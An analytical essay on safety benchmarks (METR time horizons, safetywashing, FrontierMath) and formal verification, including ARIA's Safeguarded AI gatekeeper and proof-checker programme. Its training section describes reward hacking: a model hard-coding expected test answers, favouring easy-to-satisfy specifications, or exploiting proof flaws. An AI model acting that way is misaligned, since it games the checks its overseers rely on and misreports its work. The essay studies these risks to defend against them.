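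OpenAI published its reviewers' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer. METR later used the estimates to check its own measure of AI progress.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for safety reasons. Capable AI could help develop weapons or copy itself beyond human control, and many AI companies had promised to base their safeguards on measures of what their models could do. Ordinary benchmarks tracked this poorly over time, because a test hard enough for a new model was useless for an old one.

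They used 170 tasks, from choosing which of four files is a script, which takes a person three seconds, to software projects that take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, so that METR could measure how long they took. METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part in parentheses is zero, so p is 50 percent.

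OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons for 80 percent success are four to six times shorter, which suggests a β of roughly 0.86 with natural logarithms. At that value, o3 would succeed 80 percent of the time on a task that takes a person 22 minutes and about 23 percent of the time on one that takes seven hours and 20 minutes.

The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could manage two-second tasks. People well beyond safety research now use METR's chart to gauge AI progress in general.

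The safety motive probably influenced this measure more than it influenced SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of comparing AI with human working time to Richard Ngo, and similar ideas to Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, all of whom write about AI risk. METR's concerns also influenced its choice of tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that METR chose tasks that would indicate whether AI could help with AI research. A company could have paid for METR's 2,529 hours of human attempts, but it had little to gain from a scale that compares its latest product with GPT-2.

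Without safety motives, the best-known measure might have been in dollars. At about the same time, another group released SWE-Lancer, a set of 1,400 freelance programming jobs that paid more than $1 million in total. A business can use it to estimate what a model's work might be worth. METR's unit is better suited to assessing whether a model could carry out a long and dangerous project without help.

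But the measure has lost much of its original meaning, even though it is still popular. METR's estimates depend heavily on which people it times. In one experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code than the people who maintained it, so a job that takes a maintainer ten minutes could count as 50 minutes to three hours of work if METR timed contractors instead. Models also do worse on messier tasks of the same length, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that computers can score all of METR's tasks automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. So a model with a one-month horizon on these tasks might not be able to do a month of an employee's work.

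METR published its data, which lets outsiders test the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed the data, which by then covered 228 tasks. It found that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship bends for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. It also notes that the full curve of success rates is more informative than the single number on the chart. A company deciding on safeguards should probably use the curve, because a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task may already be too high.

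### The safetywashing test

A test can have a safety purpose and still measure little besides general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a three-step check for this. It defined safetywashing as presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Then they combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across the models. This combination captured about 70 percent of the variation in the scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are in the same order, while −1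 means the order is exactly reversed.

Correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 counted as clearly low, though some below −0.4 were also called "low". For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
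| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching users' preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Supervising AI on expert questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's views | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

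Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A company can raise its score on those benchmarks by building a bigger model and then announce that the model is safer.

GPQA is a good example of a benchmark whose users dropped its safety purpose. Its difficult science questions were written partly so that researchers could practice supervising AI systems that knew more than they did. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used it alongside the standard academic test MMLU to measure a model's general knowledge. Other people could use the questions unchanged because the safety purpose was in the experiment planned around them.

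The test also shows how a small design choice can make a measure more useful for safety. A well-calibrated model is right 90 percent of the time when it says it is 90 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, penalizes poor calibration but also rewards accuracy. In the simplest case it works out as

calibration error + p · (1 − p)

where p is how often the model is right. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Their calibration errors are both zero, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and lower is better. The more accurate model wins without being any better at judging its own certainty. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96. When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration error, the correlation fell to 0.20.

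They prefer safeguards built into a test's formula to instructions about how to use the test, because the safeguards persist better and people ignore instructions. For example, the bias test BBQ includes questions with clear answers as a point of comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a measure of safety, although they mostly measure reading ability.

### Objections and later work

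A property can be important even if its correlation is high. If better models know more about ethics, that may be a benefit. Ren and colleagues would reply that the world will get this benefit anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. This argument about additionality is sound as long as future models follow the same pattern as the 26 in the sample.

The test also compares different models, while much safety research tries to improve one model at a time. A training method could halve a model's false statements without making it more capable, and TruthfulQA might measure that improvement well. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can help compare techniques on a single model, but they expect people to stop holding the model constant once a measure becomes popular.

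The treatment of negative correlations is less convincing. Ren and colleagues say that WMDP isn't prone to safetywashing because more capable models do worse on it. Scaling doesn't improve the score, but a developer could improve it by making a model more ignorant in general. A correlation of −0.88 means that the benchmark ranks models in nearly the reverse order of a capability test.

Their conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive also goes too far. It rests partly on how closely scores on MT-Bench and a similar test track capability. These benchmarks measure whether people and AI judges like a chatbot's answers, while alignment theorists worry about systems that give likable answers for bad reasons. Although the correlation is strong evidence against using MT-Bench to measure alignment, it is weak evidence against trying to achieve alignment.

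Researchers have since used the method to choose tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used data and code from Ren and colleagues to find nine benchmarks that didn't simply measure capability. It then combined three jailbreak tests into one because they ranked models so similarly. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots. A low correlation doesn't by itself show that a test is good, since a test that ranked models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

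Desai and colleagues examined whether tests with the same safety label agree with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others of the same kind. Several types of safety test also ranked models much as capability tests did, which partly confirmed the 2024 results.

The scoring method affected how closely two tests agreed at least as much as their subjects did. Two tests that both used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree, even if one tested reasoning and the other tested refusal of harmful requests. A developer could therefore seem to become safer by getting better at producing answers that language models grade highly. Desai and colleagues do not blame the tests for every disagreement, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

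Wang and colleagues found a simple flaw in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI behavior as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how many of its warnings are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69 without reading the records. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all of them could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent.

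They also give a reason to be careful with all of these correlations. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless records in R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks in AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had more models than this, but many came from the same companies and so weren't fully independent. Small differences in the table, such as between 0.82 and 0.78, therefore mean very little.

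For a funder, the test is more useful for rejecting claims than for supporting them. A proposed safety benchmark that reproduces the capability ranking probably has a small Δu. If a benchmark passes, someone still has to show that its scores predict something dangerous.

### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were secret so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25 percent of them. Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in an updated version of its paper that day.

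*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email. Many people thought only Epoch would have the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all except a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It had also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in the LessWrong discussion and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

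Several commenters thought this promise did not address the main problem. A company with the problems and answers can test dozens of small experimental models on them and keep the best designs, which speeds up research even if no model ever trains on the problems. If Epoch had kept the answers, OpenAI would have received only an occasional score for a finished model, which is much less useful for choosing between designs. Some contributors probably hoped their work would warn of dangerous progress, but it may have slightly sped up that progress.

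Others were less worried. One asked why a few hundred problems would matter to a company that already had a vast supply of hard ones. Another thought the benefit of informing the public about AI progress outweighed the harm from acceleration, but agreed that Epoch should have been open about the arrangement. That criticism of the secrecy seems right. The size of the acceleration is unknown, but contributors should have been able to weigh it for themselves.

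OpenAI had access to FrontierMath that its competitors lacked, and outsiders didn't know. The benchmark would have been more trustworthy if OpenAI had seen less of it and if more about the contract had been public, although publishing the problems themselves would have spoiled them. The Decoder quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying that he believed OpenAI's result but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

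Even then, 50 problems can reveal only large discrepancies. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent, its score on 50 problems will usually fall between about 13 and 37 percent. A test of this size would expose a model that had memorized most of its answers, but not one whose designers had used the other 250 problems to gain a few points.

A commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. If a safety funder had paid for the benchmark instead, OpenAI could still have paid someone else to write hard problems. But for a sum many foundations could afford, the safety funder could have bought a set of 300 problems whose solutions no AI company had seen.

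## Formal specification languages and verification tools

Even a good evaluation suite tests only a sample of an AI system's behavior. Formal verification can cover every possible situation, but only if someone can describe those situations and define bad behavior in exact mathematical terms.

### One small program

Suppose a programmer wants a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Given [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it should return [2, 3]. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for this task. It sets two conditions:

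1. Every element of the result appears in both lists.
2. No element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers labeled this specification strong, but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The first condition should require an element to appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists.

One program that meets the corrected specification starts with an empty result and goes through the first list. It adds each element that is also in the second list and isn't already in the result.

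The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true while the program runs. Here the invariant is that the result contains exactly those elements processed so far that are also in the second list, once each. This is true at the start, when the program has processed nothing and the result is empty. If it is true before the program processes an element, it is also true afterward, because the program adds the element only when it is in the second list and not already in the result. When the program reaches the end of the first list, the invariant is the same as the specification.

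A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. It doesn't have to find the proof, so its core, the kernel, can be small enough for experts to inspect line by line. People can therefore accept a proof that passes the check, even if it came from an AI they don't trust. But the checker would also accept a valid proof that the empty-list function meets GPT-4's original specification, so somebody still has to notice that the specification is wrong.

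### Who was already building these tools

The leading specification languages came from people who wanted reliable software or mathematics. Leslie Lamport developed TLA+ in the 1990s to describe a system's design rather than its code. A companion model checker searches the states that the design can reach for one that breaks a rule. Dafny, which Rustan Leino introduced in 2010, is a programming language with room for specifications like the one above. An automatic solver tries to prove them, with hints from the programmer. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, can express almost any mathematics, but a person or an AI has to write more of the proof. All three are free and open source.

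Companies adopted such tools where rare failures were expensive. Amazon Web Services turned to model checking because its systems could reach far too many states to test. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that events people dismiss as one in a million happen every second in systems that large. Facebook chose a method that requires less work but proves much less. Its Infer tool checks each change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, but only for a couple of common types of error.

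The most ambitious demonstration was funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) aimed to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. At the start, professional hackers had six weeks to attack a small quadcopter, and they learned to seize control of it in flight. Researchers then replaced much of its software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The hackers got the full source code and another six weeks, but failed to break in.

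In the next phase, the researchers left an unverified Linux system on board to run the camera and gave the hackers complete control of it. The hackers destroyed the camera software during a flight but couldn't affect how the aircraft flew. They also failed to break into a Boeing helicopter that used the same approach and was large enough for two pilots. This account comes from people involved in the program, but the tests were demanding. However, they excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

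The isolation depended on seL4, a small operating system core that predated the program. It has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. At that rate, proving a million lines of code correct would take 1,100 person-years, and larger codebases are probably harder per line. Fisher and colleagues also cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. They point out that software companies rarely pay for the damage their bugs cause, so most had little reason to fund verification.

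AI could reduce the work of writing specifications, and Microsoft was working on this before ARIA's program began. Its TiCoder system, from 2022, writes several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. Lahiri reports that, in a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. Another system, 3DGen, turns the prose of internet standards into formal specifications and then into code with a proof of correctness, and has done so for 20 data formats.

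Companies also train AI to write proofs. Microsoft researchers helped build Auto-Verus, which learned from its own filtered output and became 3.6 times as accurate as GPT-4o at writing proofs about programs written in Rust. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and DeepSeek's Prover-V2 learned to write formal mathematical proofs through reinforcement learning. Their makers mostly wanted better reasoning, and mathematics has problems whose answers a computer can check.

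Without any safety program, the world would still have had free specification languages, evidence that verified software resists attack, and companies working to make specifications and proofs easier to produce. Much less of this work dealt with the physical world or the chance that an AI system controlling a machine would hurt someone.

### The gatekeeper

ARIA's program started with that gap. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple argued that tests of a finite set of questions provide very little assurance about how a model will behave when people use it in other ways. He wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition. For a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

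1. AI systems help engineers build a mathematical model of the grid and write down what counts as unsafe.
2. People audit the model and the safety specification.
3. Developers train an AI controller for the grid, and another AI searches for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below an agreed limit.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, tests the proof. If it passes, the controller can go into use.

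This process is the gatekeeper. The program had one track for the modeling language and software, another for machine learning, and a third for applications such as grids and clinical trials.

Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries and companies compete over AI. In a simplified model with illustrative figures, he assumed they expected that using powerful AI only with such guarantees would take 30 years of research and yield 3 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A successful program would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent, he estimated, making cooperation a rational choice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, argued more generally that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

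Hardly anyone else was working on such guarantees, so ARIA had a good case that work on the gatekeeper would not have happened without it, whether or not the gatekeeper would have succeeded.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track

In its call for proposals, ARIA (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million for the machine-learning work, with applications due on October 1. By late November it had cancelled the competition. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. He thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable because he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon "by default". When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

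ARIA applied the additionality test as a funder should. It reassessed when others would build the same capabilities, decided this would happen sooner than it had expected, and stopped. If its team had finished in late 2027 and AI companies had reached the same capabilities by the middle of that year, ARIA would have spent £18 million on an inferior version of what already existed.

ARIA's evidence was less specific than its conclusion. Dalrymple cited the last four or five frontier models, all of which had exceeded his expectations, and METR's measurements of how well they handled software tasks. But the track had four aims, set out in a later edition of the 2024 thesis, and general progress in software bears on some of them more than others:

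- AI that helps experts turn their knowledge into formal models. Microsoft was already doing similar work for software, so "by default" is a fair description.
- AI that reasons consistently about probabilities within such a model. Better general models may manage this, though skill at programming is only indirect evidence.
- AI that establishes a limit on the chance of harm. Companies that train AI to write proofs are developing part of this skill.
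- Controllers with a safer backup that takes over when the checker can't verify the main one. A company selling chatbots or coding assistants has little reason to make these.

The expectation that companies would build the capabilities also doesn't account for what form those capabilities would take. ARIA had planned to put this research in one institution with strong security and keep much of it private. A board would have decided what to release by weighing benefits to humanity against risks. When ARIA cancelled the track, it gave up this influence over the capabilities as well as the head start.

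The decision still looks right. An institution with £18 million could not have kept up with companies spending billions, and its governance would have had little influence if everyone preferred the companies' models.

### Whether the tooling passes the same test

ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in the program's May 2026 thesis. She gave a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

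The case for tooling is that better AI makes the tools more useful, but better AI also gives everyone else more reason to build them. A proof checker does much more good if AI agents can write thousands of proofs a day than if hardly anyone can write them. Using invented numbers, suppose better AI raises a tool's usefulness, u, from 10 to 40 but cuts ARIA's head start from three years to six months. If 30 percent of users get the tool early, the timing effect falls from 9 (10 × 3 × 0.3) to 6 (40 × 0.5 × 0.3).

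AI also makes such tools cheaper to build. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists without help, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A company that wanted a faster proof checker in 2027 could have AI agents write much of it. Agents help less with getting many organizations to agree on a common language or with deciding what counts as harm.

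The test could therefore weaken the case for some of the tooling more than for the rest, because the features in the May 2026 thesis range from ones that AI companies need for their own work to ones with almost no customers.

### A common modeling language

Engineers describe electrical circuits with differential equations, queues with Markov processes and concurrent software with other notations. A power grid involves all of these, so ARIA wants a common foundation on which people can define such languages and connect models written in them. It hopes to build this foundation on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

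TLA+ and Dafny don't attempt this. Researchers could define most of the mathematics in Lean, but somebody would have to choose the definitions and write them. HACMS is a partial precedent because its researchers described the whole quadcopter in one language and used it to combine proofs about different components. However, that description covered the architecture of a computer system and didn't extend to things like weather or electricity demand.

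ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August 2026, according to its program page. Together they are supposed to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Without ARIA, academics would probably have kept working on parts of this for years, but with no shared deadline or obligation to make the parts fit together. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases. Edgar Codd devised that model at IBM, so companies do sometimes pay for such foundations, but none of the companies discussed here seems to be paying for this one. ARIA therefore has a strong claim to additionality, though the languages will be worth little if nobody adopts them.

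### A limit on harm

A safety specification needs a precise definition of harm. The example in the 2024 thesis counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, and that person is not harmed if the AI does nothing) < 0.0001

Take an invented case in which an AI adjusts one patient's insulin for a year. Doing nothing means leaving the dose at its usual setting. The model of the patient gives these probabilities:

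| | Not harmed if the AI does nothing | Harmed if the AI does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed with the AI in control | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.0020 |
| Not harmed with the AI in control | 0.9897 | 0.0083 | 0.9980 |
| Total | 0.9900 | 0.0100 | 1.0000 |

The AI reduces the patient's risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, but it still violates the rule because the probability that it harms a patient who would otherwise have been fine is 0.0003, three times the limit. The rule doesn't count the harm that the AI prevents. It also becomes stricter as the number of patients grows, because it limits the chance that anyone is harmed. With 1,000 patients at equal and independent risk, the limit for each would be about one in 10 million.

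In other cases the rule is far too lenient. If a patient would die without a life-support machine, an AI that runs the machine can't breach the limit by harming that patient, because doing nothing would have harmed them too. How strict the rule is therefore depends heavily on how people define "doing nothing".

A clinical trial couldn't check this limit. It could estimate the two totals, 0.2 percent and 1 percent, but those are consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.2 percent that the AI harms someone who would otherwise have been fine. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the AI, so the calculation needs a model that covers both cases, and the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

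Ammann keeps this type of limit in the new thesis. Of all the features, it owes the most to concern about AI safety. Developers of mainstream tools would be slow to add it, because their users mostly want to know whether software does what it should. Checking that doesn't require a probability of injury or a comparison with what would have happened if the software had done nothing. Medical regulators and insurers might eventually ask for something similar.

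### Two kinds of uncertainty

The insulin model has to represent things nobody knows for certain. Past records give reasonable probabilities for some of them, such as how often the patient skips lunch. This is called Bayesian uncertainty. There may be no basis for assigning probabilities to others, such as how a new illness will change the patient's response to insulin. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

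ARIA wants one language that can express both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Suppose a guarantee must keep the probability that an AI causes harm below a set limit, and that probability is 0.00002 if an illness has little effect and 0.00015 if it has a large one. The average is 0.000085, which is below the limit. But nobody has grounds for treating the two cases as equally likely, so the guarantee has to hold in the worse case, and it doesn't, because 0.00015 is above the limit.

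TLA+ and Dafny already handle the worst case, because they check every possibility, however unlikely. Academic tools such as the probabilistic model checker PRISM combine worst cases with probabilities, mainly for systems with a limited number of states. ARIA is trying to extend this to continuous physical systems and to the common language. Researchers were moving in that direction anyway, so the program more plausibly sped up this feature than created it.

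### Storage for AI agents

Most people store formal proofs in text files, like other code. ARIA wants a database in which an AI agent can save a theorem only if it comes with a proof that passes the checker. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would merge the results. When two changes conflict, it would identify the broken rule instead of just showing two versions of the text. Adding a fact wouldn't require checking everything again.

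The database would also store certificates, which are compact evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, suppose a heating controller reduces the gap between the actual and desired temperature by 20 percent every minute. The square of the gap is a certificate that the temperature can't drift away, because it shrinks to 64 percent of its previous value each minute. Nobody could write such a certificate by hand for a controller made of neural networks, but an AI might learn one. The thesis's reading list includes academic work on this from 2021, three years before the program began.

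AI companies probably would have built much of this storage anyway, because training a model on proofs requires checking enormous numbers of them quickly, and running many agents at once requires combining their work. These companies have more money than ARIA and need the storage more urgently. They might well have kept their systems private, so ARIA's main influence here would be to make the storage open.

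ARIA wants checking to be fast and parallel but also wants the trusted part to stay small. These requirements conflict somewhat, because a complicated checker that runs on many processors gives experts more code to inspect. A company in a hurry might accept that, but a safety-motivated builder could add value by keeping a slow, simple checker to recheck the most important results.

### Auditing specifications

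Once AI writes the proofs, most of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is paying for interfaces that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can audit the work of many agents.

Lahiri describes a method that automates part of this job. It takes a correct answer, alters it, and measures how many of the altered answers the specification rejects. For the lists above, the correct answer is [2, 3], and the altered answers could include [], [2], [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. GPT-4's original specification rejects only the last two, for a score of 50 percent, while the corrected one rejects all four. On a larger set of specifications, the method found five errors in the human experts' labels.

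Every company that sells AI-written code has a reason to want tools for auditing it, because customers complain when a program does the wrong thing. So auditing tools for ordinary software would have arrived without ARIA, perhaps within months. The companies have less reason to help epidemiologists audit disease models or to ask the public how much risk is acceptable, and ARIA funds research on both.

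It also calls for a way for one organization to check another's proof without seeing its secrets, and to confirm that the proof applies to the system actually in use. Banks and software suppliers have some use for this. But a regulator that doesn't trust an AI company would need it most, and regulators seldom build their own tools.

### Open licensing

Funded teams must release their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licenses, so that users can choose either, and must promise not to use their patents aggressively. Documents carry a license that lets anyone reuse them with credit. ARIA's February 2025 call for proposals gives a safety reason for these terms. The toolkit was to become a platform on which many parties could check whether AI systems complied with international rules, so those parties would need to trust it.

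A specification language would have been released on much the same terms anyway, since the leading ones were already open source. seL4 was also open source, and HACMS put its quadcopter code online. CompCert, a verified compiler that commercial users have to pay for, is an exception. The patent promise is a modest improvement. The terms matter more for the storage system, which an AI company would have had good reason to keep private. The safety reason for openness has also weakened, since ARIA no longer expects timely agreement on gatekeepers.

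### Cybersecurity uses the least distinctive features

The program's latest call invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each product, according to ARIA's program page in November 2026. This plan closely resembles HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA.

Dalrymple's favored demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now rely on. Its specification might require it to drop every message without valid credentials. That rule doesn't involve probabilities, a weather model or a comparison with doing nothing, and HACMS proved something similar about a quadcopter years ago. This work therefore has the least need for the features that most plausibly depend on safety motives.

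The applications that did need them have mostly lost their funding. ARIA decided not to open the second phase of its original applications track, for which it had budgeted £8.4 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. First-phase projects continue. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and modelled their work. A supply chain combines physical delays, random demand and human decisions, so it would test the common language much better than a firewall would.

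Better security is still valuable, and ARIA may get it sooner than the market would. But a funder who wants to preserve what is distinctive about the toolkit should make sure at least one demanding physical application survives.

### Letting AI companies train on the toolkit

ARIA expects AI companies to use the toolkit for training. Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that the companies are eager for hard new tasks, and that verifying a firewall or an encryption protocol would be a good one. He said the models would learn to prove things with ARIA's tools, which would make the tools more valuable once those models were released.

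The safety argument is that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Suppose a company trains a model to write the shared-elements function and rewards it for passing three tests. A function that stores the three expected answers would earn the full reward. That function couldn't earn a reward that depends on a proof, because the proof has to cover every possible pair of lists.

A model can still cheat if the specification is weak. Under GPT-4's original specification, the function that always returns an empty list would earn the reward every time. If the model also writes the specification, training may favor specifications that are easy to satisfy. Auto-Verus filtered out weak specifications before training, which helps but depends on the quality of the filter.

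False assumptions can also let errors past a proof. Fisher and colleagues describe how the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, despite its proof, in a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. Regehr was looking for bugs in general, whereas training would repeatedly reward an AI for exploiting any flaw that let a false proof through.

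The plan also has a side effect on capabilities, since skill at long formal arguments probably helps with mathematics and programming more widely, and so perhaps with AI research. When a proof fails, the tools may also produce an example of the program going wrong, which can help attackers exploit the flaw as well as help defenders fix it.

ARIA's two arguments are in tension. It cancelled the machine-learning track because companies would develop the capabilities anyway, yet it expects its tasks to be "invaluable" to those companies. ARIA can claim much credit for better proof-writing only if the tasks make a large difference, but in that case it is also speeding up the progress that overtook its own plans.

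The tasks would probably change what the models are good at only slightly. Companies already train on mathematics, and tasks about firewalls and encryption would direct some of that effort toward defense, which is a reasonable goal. The extra speed is probably small, because Lean already supplies a trusted checker and AI can generate new problems to prove. ARIA should still keep some tasks secret to use as tests.

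### Releases, users and upkeep

There is little public evidence of what the program has produced. In April 2026, its shared GitHub repository contained five commits (recorded sets of changes). The tools it listed included one for switching between settings for AI coding assistants and one for keeping local copies of other people's code. Both are small conveniences for programmers, and neither checks proofs. Funded teams may publish their work elsewhere, so the repository probably understates the program's output.

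ARIA's 2026 thesis and program pages list many funded researchers but no outside organization that has switched to the toolkit, as Apollo did to Inspect. It is early to expect many users, because the toolkit's builders started only in mid-2025 and had to spend much of their first year finding out what other teams needed. For now, though, almost no one has the shaped version, so the shaping effect is close to zero.

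The program ends in late 2027. The grants for the storage system and the human interfaces last 27 and 30 months, so they will run out at about the same time, when outsiders might be starting to rely on the software. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the questions ARIA is still trying to answer.

Formal tools need regular maintenance because a small change to a program can invalidate long stretches of its proof, and someone has to keep the definitions in a library of models consistent. If five engineers cost a hypothetical £1 million a year, five years of upkeep would cost £5 million, less than a tenth of the program's budget. ARIA could set that money aside before the grants end, or make its last awards to an organization that has agreed to maintain the toolkit.
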